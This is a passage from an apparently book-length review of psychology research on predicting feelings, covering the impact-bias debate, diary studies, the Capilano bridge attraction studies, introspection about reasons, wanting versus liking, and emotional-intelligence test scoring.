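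Gosling gives the example of an HIV clinic whose clients are usually less upset by a positive result than they had expected. The clinic could still use their forecasts to decide who most needs a counsellor, but with a correlation of .28 between forecasts and feelings, this would help only a little. If the clinic picked the fifth of its clients with the gloomiest forecasts, about 32 per cent of them would be among the most upset fifth, compared with 20 per cent if it picked at random (assuming that forecasts and feelings follow bell curves). The clinic also could not take each forecast at face value, even after correcting for the average overestimate. If forecasts and feelings both had a standard deviation of two points, the typical error would be 2.4 points, compared with 2 points if the clinic ignored the forecasts and assumed that every client would feel average.

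The tutor and the clinic both want to compare people. But someone choosing between two jobs needs her forecasts to rank her own options correctly, and a correlation across people gives little information about whether they do.

### What people think the question means

Levine and colleagues suspected that part of the error comes from how researchers ask their questions. Most forecasting studies ask people how happy they will be in general after an event, and later ask how happy they are in general without mentioning the event. Someone who has just imagined losing an election may take the first question to mean how happy she will feel about the loss. If she predicts that feeling correctly but later reports her overall mood, her forecast will look wrong.

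This is different from focalism, in which people understand the question but answer it wrongly. Both make forecasts too extreme, so a researcher who looks only at the forecasts can't tell them apart.

Levine and colleagues varied both the question students answered when predicting their happiness and the one they answered when reporting it. Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, students in California, Texas and Washington, DC, imagined that Barack Obama had won a few days earlier. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half predicted how happy they would feel about Obama's election. One to three days after he won, half of each group rated their happiness in general and the other half rated their happiness about the result. The analysis covers the 394 students with a clear preference, 238 for Obama and 156 for John McCain.

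The wording of the first question hardly changed the forecasts. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama's supporters forecast 7.43 when asked how they would feel in general and 7.50 when asked how they would feel about the result. McCain's supporters forecast 3.01 and 3.06. But the measured error depended heavily on the wording of the later question. The table gives the errors as effect sizes, in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

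| Later question | Obama supporters | McCain supporters | Correlation of forecast and feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness in general | less happy than forecast (0.48) | happier than forecast (1.44) | .30 |
| Happiness about the result | slightly happier than forecast (0.17) | about as forecast (0.05) | .89 |

The correlation of .89 is weaker evidence of accurate prediction than it seems, because it combines supporters of both candidates. A student could have predicted much of her answer just from knowing which candidate she supported. Asking how happy she is that Obama won is also close to asking which candidate she supports. Levine and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling students to report the emotion they were feeling at that moment.

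They also tested how people read the question. Two hundred students imagined that their candidate had won the next election. Of the 99 who predicted their happiness "in general", 75 per cent said they took this to mean how happy they would feel when the result came to mind. The other 25 per cent took it to mean how they would feel for most of the day. The first group predicted more happiness than the second (7.74 against 7.04). Similarly, if a friend asks Ines how happy she will be in her new job, she may answer with how happy she will feel when she thinks about having it.

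If people misread the question, making it clearer should reduce the error. In the exam study, 181 psychology students at the University of California, Irvine, predicted how happy they would be in the week after they learned a mid-term grade. Half answered only the usual general question. The rest first said how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it clear that the general question was about something else. The table shows the results for the 140 students who did worse than they expected; the other 41 did as well as they expected or better. Only the students who answered the extra questions forecast their happiness about the grade.

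| Forecast | Forecast | Felt | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In general, usual procedure | 4.42 | 6.36 | −1.94 |
| In general, after the two extra questions | 5.40 | 6.03 | −0.63 |
| About the grade | 4.34 | 4.04 | +0.30 |

The extra questions cut the error by two-thirds, and the small error about the grade itself could be due to chance. But across all the students who forecast their happiness about the grade, the correlation between forecast and feeling was only .31. Many students were therefore wrong even though the average forecast was right, perhaps because a grade "lower than expected" could be anything from a slightly worse B to a fail.

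In a follow-up with 163 students, the extra questions reduced the share who misread the general question from 63 to 39 per cent. They also raised students' forecasts of their happiness after a poor grade from 3.48 to 4.94. But Levine and colleagues estimate that the change in how students read the question accounts for only about 0.14 points of that rise. Either the extra questions also made forecasts milder in some other way, or students did not report accurately how they had read the question.

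Levine and colleagues pooled 84 studies with 9,870 participants. They sorted the results by whether the later question about feelings mentioned the event and how soon after the event it was asked. The figures are average effect sizes, and a positive number means that people predicted stronger feelings than they later reported.

| Later question | Immediately after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
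| In general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| About the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.80 differs reliably from zero, and it comes from the procedure that most researchers had used. The figures for questions about the event each come from just seven studies.

### Wilson and Gilbert's objections

Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted its claim, classified studies badly, combined conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Levine, Lench and colleagues defended their work in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013).

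The estimates differ most for questions about the event that were asked immediately after it. Levine and colleagues had put the average error at −0.01. Wilson and Gilbert calculated very different figures for four of the seven studies and put the average at 0.50, or 0.35 without the controversial ones. One disputed study followed students on spring break, who had expected both more pleasant and more unpleasant feelings than they had. Levine and colleagues entered this study as zero, whereas Wilson and Gilbert counted both errors as overestimates. Levine and colleagues object that no other study was treated this way, and that the same rule would have reversed the bias in many of Wilson and Gilbert's own landmark studies. They are right to ask for a consistent rule, but a score of zero hides the fact that the students overestimated both kinds of feeling.

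The two sides also disagreed about what counts as "immediately". In the 1998 experiment with the playpen story, readers rated how well written the story was and how much it held their attention before they reported how they felt. Levine and colleagues classed such reports as delayed. Wilson and Gilbert thought this made no sense, since people who have just read about a child's death must still be thinking about it.

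Levine and colleagues ran a similar experiment. One group read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Three other groups, of about 90 people each, read the article and rated how bad they felt on a nine-point scale.

| Rating | Average |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 4.92 |
| Felt immediately | 4.33 |
| Felt after the questions about the writing | 3.41 |
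| Felt after a neutral two-minute video | 2.93 |

The difference between the forecast and the immediate rating was not statistically reliable, though a comparison between groups of this size could easily miss a real difference of half a point. Answering a few questions about the writing lowered the rating by almost a point, which supports classing such reports as delayed. The experiment also shows how quickly a feeling can fade, as Wilson and Gilbert have long argued. Participants did not forecast how they would feel two minutes later, so the experiment can't show whether people foresee such a quick decline.

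Wilson and Gilbert offered another explanation of the exam study, which was that the extra questions made students think less about the grade. Levine and colleagues reply that both questions were about the grade, and that students who answered them expected to think about it roughly as much as the others did (5.83 against 5.65 out of 9). They also repeated the space-accident experiment that Wilson and colleagues had used to test focalism. Expecting to think more about the accident and misreading the question were each independently associated with gloomier forecasts.

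Levine and colleagues have shown that the usual pair of questions exaggerates the error, and that a group's average forecast can be close to the truth when both questions concern the same event. But Wilson and Gilbert are right that an error remains. Students who had the general question clarified still overestimated how much a bad grade would lower their happiness. If the meta-analysis leaves out conditions designed to weaken the bias, the average error for delayed questions about the event rises from 0.37 to 0.53. Levine and colleagues also accept that people overestimate how often they will think about an event and how much it will affect their general mood.

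A later study suggests that clear questions don't always remove the error. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked 295 people to name a personal event about four weeks away whose outcome was almost certain, such as buying a home, having dinner at their mother-in-law's, or telling their family about bad medical results. They predicted how they would feel shortly after the event, from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), and answered the same question by telephone within eight hours of it. The average forecast was 6.99, and the average rating afterwards was 7.49. People who forecast higher ratings tended to give higher ones later, but most events felt better than expected, and the error was larger for unpleasant events.

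### Intensity, frequency and mood

People might foresee how strongly they will feel about an event but not how often they will feel that way. Lench, Levine and colleagues (*When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, 2019) therefore asked about each separately. They studied 643 students before and after a mid-term exam, and 706 Americans before and after the 2016 presidential election. Participants predicted how intensely they would feel happy or unhappy about the outcome (angry or scared, for those who dreaded a Trump victory), how frequently they would feel it, and how the outcome would affect their mood. They also answered the usual question about their feelings in general. The table shows how far they overestimated each.

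| What people forecast | Exam, two days later | Election, days later | Election, three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 2.02 | 1.32 | 1.98 |
| Intensity | 0.36 | about 0 | 0.18 |
| Frequency | 1.16 | 1.44 | 1.36 |
| Mood | 0.55 | 0.84 | 1.76 |

People were best at predicting the intensity of their feelings. Lench and colleagues suggest this is because people think about the event both when they make the forecast and when they report how they feel about it. How often they will feel that way depends on what else happens that week, which they can't know. Laboratory experiments supported this account. Changing how important an event seemed changed the errors in forecasts of intensity, and changing how often people thought about it changed the errors in forecasts of frequency.

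The rows are not strictly comparable. The election study measured intensity on a nine-point scale, but frequency and mood on eleven-point scales with steps of ten percentage points. Converted to percentages, people overestimated the share of the day they would spend in the mood they predicted by about 8 percentage points in the week of the election and 18 percentage points three weeks later. The exam study instead asked students how much the grade had affected their mood, which required them to judge what had caused it, and they may have judged wrongly.

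People can predict intensity well over much longer periods. *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001* (Doré, Meksin and colleagues, 2016) analysed surveys that 202 American adults completed days after the attacks and again in 2002, 2004 and 2011. Each time, people rated their sadness, fear and anger about the attacks from 1 to 5 and predicted how they would feel around the time of the next survey. They underestimated their feelings by 0.13 points over one year, made no reliable error over two, and overestimated them by 0.16 points over seven.

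Their relative accuracy was also good. People who forecast one point more negative feeling than others felt about 0.6 points worse a year later and 0.8 points worse after seven years. People also foresaw which feelings would last. Just after the attacks they felt about equally afraid and angry, but they expected anger to exceed fear by 0.50 points a year later, and the actual difference was 0.52.

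The attacks had already happened, so people could base their forecasts on what they felt rather than having to imagine the event. Those initial feelings explain part of the accuracy, but the forecasts still predicted later feelings after Doré and colleagues controlled for them. Only about a tenth of the 2,117 people who answered in 2001 completed all four surveys. They were similar in age, sex, politics and religion to people who dropped out after the first survey. But people who fill in a 17-page questionnaire about the attacks four times in ten years probably still care about them, which may make their feelings steadier and easier to predict.

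These findings do not show that the attacks worsened people's everyday mood for years. Levine and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries for several days, a few months before the attacks and again a few months after. The feelings they recorded did not change, yet the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when asked about the attacks. An accurate forecast of how people would feel about September 11 could therefore be a poor guide to how they would feel on an ordinary day.

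### Ordinary days

Most daily decisions concern smaller things than elections and terrorist attacks. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) followed 209 people in Australia for a week. Nine times a day, a phone app prompted them to rate, from 0 to 100, four pleasant feelings, such as relaxed and excited, and four unpleasant ones, such as sad and anxious. Each evening they predicted how they would feel the next day and then rated the day that was ending. Before the week began, they also predicted how they would feel over the whole week, and they looked back on it afterwards.

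In the table, a positive number means that people forecast more of a feeling than they reported.

| Forecast for | Compared with | Pleasant feelings | Unpleasant feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next day | average of the day's prompts | +3.27 | +5.73 |
| The next day | rating that evening | +2.07 | −0.19 |
| The next week | average of the week's prompts | +3.29 | +15.98 |
| The next week | rating at the end of the week | −2.15 | +8.10 |

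The errors for the next day are small, and the two negative numbers could be due to chance. For the week, people forecast unpleasant feelings of 39.70 but reported an average of only 23.72 when prompted, so the forecast was about two-thirds too high. They also expected slightly more pleasant feelings than they had, so they were not simply being pessimistic. The next-day forecasts may be more accurate partly because people made them while rating their feelings many times a day, which few people do in ordinary life. They made the weekly forecast before they started these ratings.

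The size of the error depends heavily on when people report their feelings. Participants rated unpleasant feelings at 23.72 in the moment, 29.45 in the evening and 31.60 at the end of the week. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts match later ratings more closely than ratings made in the moment because forecasts and later ratings both draw on memory, while people answering a prompt report what they feel at the time. People who rely on memory may never notice the error, like the car owners in Schwarz and Xu's study.

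The error could also come from the prompts. People answered 71 per cent of them, and each expired after 20 minutes. If people tended to ignore their phones during a quarrel or a difficult meeting, the average of their answers would miss some of their worst moments. In that case the evening rating might be more accurate.

Relative accuracy was clear, as people who forecast more pleasant or unpleasant feelings than others also reported more of them later. That takes little foresight, since a cheerful person can safely predict a cheerful day. Comparing each person's own days is more informative about choices. When people forecast ten points more pleasant feeling than was usual for them, they felt 2.6 points more when prompted the next day. For unpleasant feelings, the figure was 2.5. People could predict which of their days would be better or worse, but on average only about a quarter of the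 difference they forecast occurred.

The single forecast for the week also predicted people's average response to the week's prompts. It did not reliably predict how they rated the week afterward, perhaps because a programming error left only 157 of these ratings.

Moeck and colleagues also analysed two weeks of diaries from 69 Stanford students and alumni. Each morning people named the thing they were least looking forward to that day and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how it would make them feel. In the evening they reported how it had. They overestimated their unpleasant feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their pleasant ones by 0.15. The errors for boredom and anxiety were about twice as large, while forecasts of sadness and disgust were accurate on average.

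People were also better at comparing these events than at comparing whole days. When they forecast one point more unpleasant feeling than usual, they felt about half a point more. For pleasant feelings, the increase was about 0.6 points. A named event probably gives people more information to base a forecast on than "tomorrow" does.

Moeck and colleagues call these errors small because each is less than 5 per cent of the scale. But the events were mild. On average, people forecast only 1.86 for unpleasant feelings and reported 1.71, where 1 means not feeling that way at all. If 1 is treated as zero, they expected about a fifth more unpleasantness than they reported. The analysis also leaves out 28 occasions when the event clearly never took place, so it doesn't count dread of, for example, a meeting that was cancelled.

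### Which forecasts people rely on

If people predict how intense a feeling will be better than how often they will feel it, it matters which prediction they base their choices on. Levine and colleagues argue that people often rely on intensity, and are often right to. Parents who have lost a child may come to feel much as they did before on most days, but the intensity of such grief is still a good reason to keep their other children safe.

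American medical students rank the hospital programmes where they want to train, and these rankings largely determine where they spend the next three to seven years. After submitting their rankings, 178 students in California told researchers that they had relied more on how intensely happy a programme would make them than on how often or for how long they would be happy. Students choosing a university, voters choosing a candidate in 2020 and people deciding whether to travel during the Covid-19 pandemic also said they had relied more on intensity.

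The medical students then predicted how they would feel one evening in the week after they learned where they were going. On nine-point scales, they forecast an average intensity of 7.64 and later reported 7.53, which was not a reliable difference. They slightly overestimated how often they would feel happy (7.27 against 7.00). They also expected to be in a happy mood for 69 per cent of the day, but were in one for 62 per cent. Individual forecasts of intensity were off by an average of 0.89 points, but some were too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancelled out in the group average.

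Students who had predicted the intensity of their happiness more accurately were more satisfied with their programmes three months after starting. This doesn't show that good forecasts led to good choices, because students who had predicted the frequency of their happiness less accurately were also more satisfied. The accuracy measures and the programme's place on a student's list together explained only 8 per cent of the differences in satisfaction. The students also had to say what they had based their decisions on, which people may not know. They had predicted only their happiness on one evening soon after the announcement, before they had worked a shift.

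## Mistaking the source of a feeling or the reason for a preference

People can be wrong about what influenced them, as the medical students may have been, and about what caused the feeling they have now. Either mistake can lead to a bad choice even before they try to predict how they will feel. Psychologists use the term misattribution for attributing a feeling to something that did not cause it. For example, Ines might be angry about a quarrel with her manager and mistake that anger for dislike of the job itself.

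The idea grew out of a theory of emotion that Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer published in 1962. They proposed that people can't identify an emotion from a pounding heart and quick breathing alone, and that they work out what they are feeling from their surroundings. If so, someone whose heart is pounding for one reason could think it has another cause.

### The woman on the bridge

In *Some Evidence for Heightened Sexual Attraction Under Conditions of High Anxiety*, Dutton and Aron (1974) looked for this mistake on two bridges over the Capilano River in North Vancouver. One was a suspension bridge of wooden boards and wire cables that swayed 230 feet above rocks and rapids. It was 450 feet long and five feet wide. The other was a solid cedar bridge ten feet above a small stream.

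On each bridge, a woman asked men aged 18 to 35 who had no female companion to fill in a short questionnaire and write a story about a picture of a young woman covering her face. She then gave each man her name and telephone number and invited him to call if he wanted to hear more about the study. She called herself Gloria on one bridge and Donna on the other, so the researchers could tell where each caller had met her. A male interviewer did the same with other men. The last two rows of the table come from a second study.

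| Interviewer and place | Approached | Took part | Took the number | Called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, suspension bridge | 33 | 23 | 18 | 9 |
| Woman, low bridge | 33 | 22 | 16 | 2 |
| Man, suspension bridge | 51 | 23 | 7 | 2 |
| Man, low bridge | 42 | 22 | 6 | 1 |
| Woman, suspension bridge (second study) | 34 | 25 | 20 | 13 |
| Woman, park beside it (second study) | 35 | 25 | 19 | 7 |

Men who met the woman on the high bridge also wrote stories with more sexual content than men who met her on the low bridge (an average of 2.47 against 1.41, on a scale from 1 to 5). The corresponding averages for men who met a male interviewer were 0.80 and 0.61, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1, so the paper must contain a reporting error.

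Dutton and Aron point out that the men had chosen which bridge to cross. The suspension bridge was a well-advertised tourist attraction that may have drawn thrill-seekers, who may be more willing to call a woman they don't know. For the second study, they therefore used only visitors to the suspension bridge. The woman met some of them on the bridge and others in a small park at least ten minutes after they had crossed, when their fear should have worn off. The men on the bridge again wrote stories with more sexual content and called more often.

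Dutton and Aron reported that the difference in calls was clearly larger than chance would produce. Szczucka (2012), in *Attraction at first fright*, found that they had divided the seven calls from the park by 23 men, although only 19 had taken the number. With the correct figure, the difference could be due to chance (p = .08). This weakens the second study, but both studies found more calls after the high bridge. Together, 22 of 38 men called after meeting the woman there, compared with 9 of 35 in the calmer places, a difference that would seldom arise by chance.

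The cause is less clear. Men were about equally willing to take the woman's number in all four places, although that was when they should have been most likely to mistake fear for attraction. They called later, when the fear had gone. Calling may still be the better measure, since taking a number commits a man to nothing. The woman may also have looked more frightened or more in need of help on a swaying bridge.

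Dutton and Aron tested that last possibility in the laboratory with 80 male first-year students. Each believed that he and an attractive woman, who was working for the researchers, would receive electric shocks in a study of learning. A coin toss decided whether he would expect a painful shock or a "mere tingle", and the researchers also varied which one he thought the woman would get. Before any shock, each man rated in private how much he would like to ask her out and to kiss her. Men expecting a painful shock averaged about 3.6 out of 5, and the others 2.8. The shock they expected the woman to get made no reliable difference, so the men weren't simply responding to a woman in distress.

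This experiment randomly assigned which men would expect a painful shock, so it avoids the problem of men choosing their bridge. But it didn't frighten them much. Those expecting a painful shock rated their feelings about it at 3.1 on a five-point scale where anything above 3 meant dislike. Szczucka notes that Kenrick, Cialdini and Linder failed to reproduce the result in four studies published in 1979, and that Riordan and Tedeschi also failed to reproduce it in 1983.

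### Confusion or amplification

People can misattribute a feeling only if they have some doubt about its source, and a man on a swaying bridge can hardly wonder why his heart is racing. Allen, Kenrick and colleagues (1989) tested the misattribution account in *Arousal and Attraction* by drawing some people's attention to the real cause of their arousal. If people had been confusing fear with desire, the reminder should have removed the effect, but the effect persisted whether the arousal came from fear or exercise. The researchers concluded that arousal strengthens whatever response a person is already inclined to make. On this account, it should make an attractive person more appealing and an unattractive one less so.

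A small study from 1983, *Anxiety increases sexual arousal*, fits their account. Twelve men watched an erotic film, and a threat of electric shock increased their erections. This measure doesn't depend on what a man thinks he is feeling.

Foster and colleagues (1998), in a paper also called *Arousal and Attraction*, pooled the experiments that had varied people's arousal. Arousal affected attraction even when its source was fairly obvious, which agrees with Allen and colleagues. But in experiments that had varied how obvious the source was, the effect seemed stronger when the source was less obvious. Foster and colleagues proposed that arousal automatically influences judgments of attraction, and that people who know its source can then correct for it. In their own experiment, people whose minds were busy with something else corrected less. On this account, confusion about the source explains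 only part of the effect, by keeping people from making that correction.

Later experiments have given mixed results. *The tell-tale heart* (Stinson, Hoplock and Huang, 2021) reports a study of 117 single women, about half of whom exercised on a step for two minutes, raising their heart rates to about 149 beats a minute. All of them then saw a photograph of a moderately attractive man they expected to talk to. On average, exercise did not change how willing they were to open up to him. Among women with high self-esteem, willingness averaged 3.36 out of 7 with exercise and 2.89 without. Among those with low self-esteem, it averaged 2.77 with exercise and 3.05 without, a difference that could be due to chance. This pattern would fit if arousal strengthens a person's usual response, since people with low self-esteem tend to hold back from strangers. But the women rated how much they would disclose,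 which isn't the same as desire.

Pizzoli, Monzani and colleagues (2020) tried to repeat the bridge study online with 30 men, who watched either frightening videos of a shark cage and a slackline walker or a video of a stroll through a forest. The frightening videos raised arousal, but none of the six ratings the men gave a woman in another video differed reliably between the two groups. With so few men, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

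Experiments with music have produced conflicting results. *How music-induced emotions affect sexual attraction* (2024) reviews one by Manuela Marin and others in which exciting piano music raised women's ratings of men's faces but had no reliable effect on men. According to Senn's *Commentary on Lee & Zaryab* (2023), Lee and Zaryab used music with a strong beat and found a very small effect in men and none in women.

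If arousal amplifies attraction, the man on the bridge may be right that he is attracted to the woman. But he is mistaken if he attributes all of the attraction to her and expects to feel the same over dinner next week. Similarly, Ines's anger after the quarrel may strengthen a real dislike of her job, and she needs to know how much of that dislike will remain on Thursday.

### Giving reasons for a preference

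Ines might try to guard against her mood by writing down what she likes and dislikes about each job. This assumes she can tell why she likes things. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have almost no access to the mental processes behind their judgments, and that their explanations are mostly plausible guesses. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson admitted in 2002 that this claim went too far. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* describes the field as still divided.

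People can explain choices they did not make. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams by taste or two teas by smell. They then secretly swapped the samples, had the shoppers try their "choice" again and asked why they preferred it. Even when the two products were very different, shoppers noticed no more than half of the swaps. Many who missed the swap explained what was good about a jam they had just turned down. Most people don't care much which free sample they get, so the shoppers may have paid little attention. Some may also have noticed the swap but been too polite to say so.

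A wrong explanation does harm only if people act on it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested whether they do. They asked 49 students to taste and rate several brands of strawberry jam, and had some of them first analyse why they liked or disliked each one. These students' ratings agreed less with those of expert tasters than the other students' ratings did. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some first explained their feelings about the courses, some rated every attribute of every course, and the rest did neither. The choices of the first two groups matched expert opinion less well than those of the third, with evaluations by students who had taken the courses serving as the expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler think that explaining made students judge by poor criteria, while rating every attribute made all the courses look much the same.

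But a student who disagrees with the experts about jam hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raise this objection themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and their experiment let people judge their own choices. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two showed paintings, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters and then, unexpectedly, got to choose one in private to take home. About three weeks later a researcher phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for.

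| Measure | Wrote about their studies | Wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the Monet (out of 9) | 7.48 | 6.59 |
| Rating of the Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 |
| Ratings of the humorous posters | 3.76 to 4.00 | 4.83 to 6.17 |
| Took a painting home | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Later satisfaction (average for all = 0) | +0.26 | −0.26 |

Wilson and colleagues explain this by the way people weigh the features of a thing. Some features are easy to put into words, and these come to mind when people look for reasons, whether or not they had affected the first impression. A made-up example shows how the choice can change. Suppose a woman's liking for a poster is

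w × (its hard-to-describe appeal) + (1 − w) × (its easy-to-describe appeal),

and that the Monet scores 9 and 4 on the two kinds of appeal and the cat 3 and 8. Normally her w is 0.8, so she likes the Monet at 8 and the cat at 4. While she is writing reasons, w falls to 0.3. The Monet drops to 5.5, the cat rises to 6.5, and she takes the cat home. In her room she no longer looks for reasons when she glances at the wall, w goes back to 0.8, and she has a poster that she likes at 4.

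The women's notes support the first half of this explanation. The women who wrote reasons gave about twice as many for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92), although the women in the other group did not much like those posters. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons also matched her later ratings very closely (an average correlation of .93). When they chose, the women who had written reasons liked their posters at least as much as the other women liked theirs, so their disappointment came later.

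The second half has less support. Only women who switched to a humorous poster should have regretted their choice. They were the least satisfied (−0.45 on an average of the five answers), but the 14 women who wrote reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than those who took one without writing reasons (−0.10 against +0.23). This gap accounts for most of the difference between the two groups, and a change of poster type can't explain it. Some of the 14 may have switched between Monet and Van Gogh, or writing reasons may have reduced their enjoyment in some other way. With groups this small, the pattern could also be due to chance.

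Women who had taken more art courses seemed less affected, perhaps because their reasons were more consistent with each other. But Wilson and colleagues had data on this for only 35 women, and the difference in later satisfaction between the more and less knowledgeable women was not statistically reliable.

Halberstadt and Levine reported in 1999 that people who analysed the reasons for their predictions were worse at predicting the results of basketball games. McMackin and Slovic found in 2000 that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements but better at estimating factual quantities. This suggests that giving reasons harms judgments that depend on an impression and helps those that depend on working something out. Neither study tested whether people later regret the choices they explain.

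Wilson and colleagues don't advise against thinking. They expect no harm from analyzing one's reasons for preferring something like a can opener, because the reasons people can name are probably the real ones. They also cite evidence that paying attention to a feeling, without trying to explain it, doesn't disrupt it. Ines can write down the salary and the job title more easily than she can describe the pleasure of being home by half past five. She knows her present job well, which should protect her to some extent, but she doesn't know the new one as well.

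### Wanting without liking

Even someone who reads her feelings correctly can want something that gives her little pleasure. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, at the University of Michigan, have argued since the late 1980s that the brain produces the pull towards a reward (wanting) and the pleasure of having it (liking) through partly separate processes. When they first made this argument, many researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, produced pleasure.

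Berridge and Robinson measured liking in animals by their facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do. In 1989, Berridge, Robinson and Isabel Venier used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine neurons that supply rats' forebrains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them by tube. But when sugar solution reached their tongues, they licked their lips as much as normal rats did.

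Other experiments increased wanting instead. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat eagerly by stimulating a brain region called the lateral hypothalamus with an electrode. The stimulation did not increase the rats' signs of enjoying the taste, and if anything it increased their signs of disgust. Susana Peciña and others found in 2003 that mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels ran faster than normal mice for a sweet reward but did not react to it with more pleasure. Injecting opium-like drugs into a tiny part of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, can increase the lip-licking itself.

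In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when a particular lever appeared, they would get a squirt of painfully salty water in the mouth. The rats learned to back away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although the solution had always tasted horrible to them. This doesn't fit Gilbert and Wilson's definition of wanting as a prediction of liking, because the rats had no memory of pleasure that could have taught them to want the solution.

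Researchers have to infer a rat's pleasure from how its tongue reacts to a taste. People can say what they feel, but experimenters can't do to them what they do to rats, so the human evidence on addiction is less direct. In a 1991 study of only five men with a history of heroin use, Richard Lamb and others reported that the men would press a lever thousands of times for a morphine injection too weak for them to tell from a placebo by how it felt. They pressed much less for the placebo.

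Parkinson's disease provides another test, because the drugs used to treat it raise or imitate dopamine. In 2006, Andrew Evans and others scanned a small group of patients. Those who took their medication compulsively released more dopamine after a dose than the others, and the amount correlated with how much they wanted the drug but not with how much they liked it. In a 2010 survey of 3,090 patients, Daniel Weintraub and others found compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or eating in 17 per cent of those on drugs that imitate dopamine and 7 per cent of those not taking them. Weintraub's team didn't ask whether the patients enjoyed these things.

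Robinson and Berridge's 1993 theory of addiction holds that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to the drug and to anything associated with it. Users then want the drug more while liking it the same or less. Brain scans have not always supported the theory. Nora Volkow and others found in 1997 that people who had been dependent on cocaine released less dopamine than others in response to a stimulant. Defenders of the theory answer that the overreaction depends on cues, such as a familiar room or a pipe, that are absent in a scanner. This is plausible, since people who have quit a drug often relapse where they used to take it, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

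The best evidence about ordinary wants is that frustration can make people want something more but like it less. Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv reported in 2010 that people who had just failed to win a prize would pay more for it than people who had not competed for it, but were more willing to trade it away once they had it. This experiment is very different from the studies of dopamine in rats. When researchers ask people how much they want a snack or a holiday, the answer usually includes how much they expect to enjoy it, and a 2016 review by Eva Pool and others showed that many human studies do not separate the two. People are most likely to want a reward strongly but enjoy it little when they have had it many times and its cues are in front of them. Ines has never done the job she is considering, so if she wants it too much, the likelier cause is that she has misjudged how much she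 would enjoy it.

The separation of wanting from liking in rats has the strongest support of these effects because several different methods produce it, although much of the work comes from one laboratory and its collaborators. Arousal probably heightens attraction in some circumstances, but the bridge studies are too small and too open to other explanations to establish this, and newer experiments have had conflicting results about whom it affects. The finding that explaining a preference leads to later regret has the weakest support, because it depends on telephone calls to 40 women about a free poster.

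## Emotional intelligence and skill at predicting feelings

Some people may be better than others at telling what they feel and predicting what they will feel. Psychologists who look for such a skill often start from emotional intelligence, which John Mayer and Peter Salovey described in 1997 as a set of four abilities: perceiving emotions, using them to aid thinking, understanding how they arise and change, and managing them in oneself and others. Managing comes last because it depends on the other three. For example, someone who can't tell that she is angry is unlikely to calm herself down.

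In *On Emotionally Intelligent Time Travel*, Dunn, Brackett and colleagues (2007) expected the abilities to understand and manage emotions to help most in predicting feelings. Someone who understands emotions should know which ones a complicated event will produce. Someone good at managing them should realise that her happiness after an election will depend partly on whether she spends the next day with fellow supporters or busy with something else. That should make her less prone to focalism and immune neglect.

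### Scoring answers about emotions

The test researchers use most is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), which has 141 questions. Test-takers rate how strongly a face expresses an emotion such as fear. They also rate the emotion in six pictures, most of them landscapes, according to Sambol, Suleyman and Ball's *The roles of ability emotional intelligence in predicting affective decision-making*. In one question about understanding emotions, a colleague has annoyed a woman by taking credit for a project, and test-takers judge how angry, annoyed or frustrated she will be when it happens again. In a question about managing emotions, they judge how well someone would preserve a carefree mood by ignoring it, thinking about what is going well, or trying to cheer up a depressed relative.

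These questions have no obvious right answers, so the test compares responses with other people's. In consensus scoring, test-takers earn credit for agreeing with a sample of more than 5,000 North Americans. Put simply, an answer that 60 per cent of the sample chose is worth 0.6 of a point. Expert scoring uses the answers of 21 members of the International Society for Research on Emotion. The two methods give nearly the same results, with correlations above .90.

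Critics object that consensus scoring rewards conventional opinions. A good ability test needs some questions that most people get wrong, but if only a tenth of the sample chooses the right answer, consensus scoring gives them less credit than the people who missed it. Expert scoring would solve this problem if experts recognized right answers that most people miss, but its close agreement with consensus scoring suggests that they rarely do on these questions. Defenders can reply that what counts as annoyance or contempt depends partly on how people use the words, so majority opinion is evidence of the right answer. Another test, the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, takes its answers from a theory about which circumstances cause which emotions, so the quality of its scoring depends on that theory.

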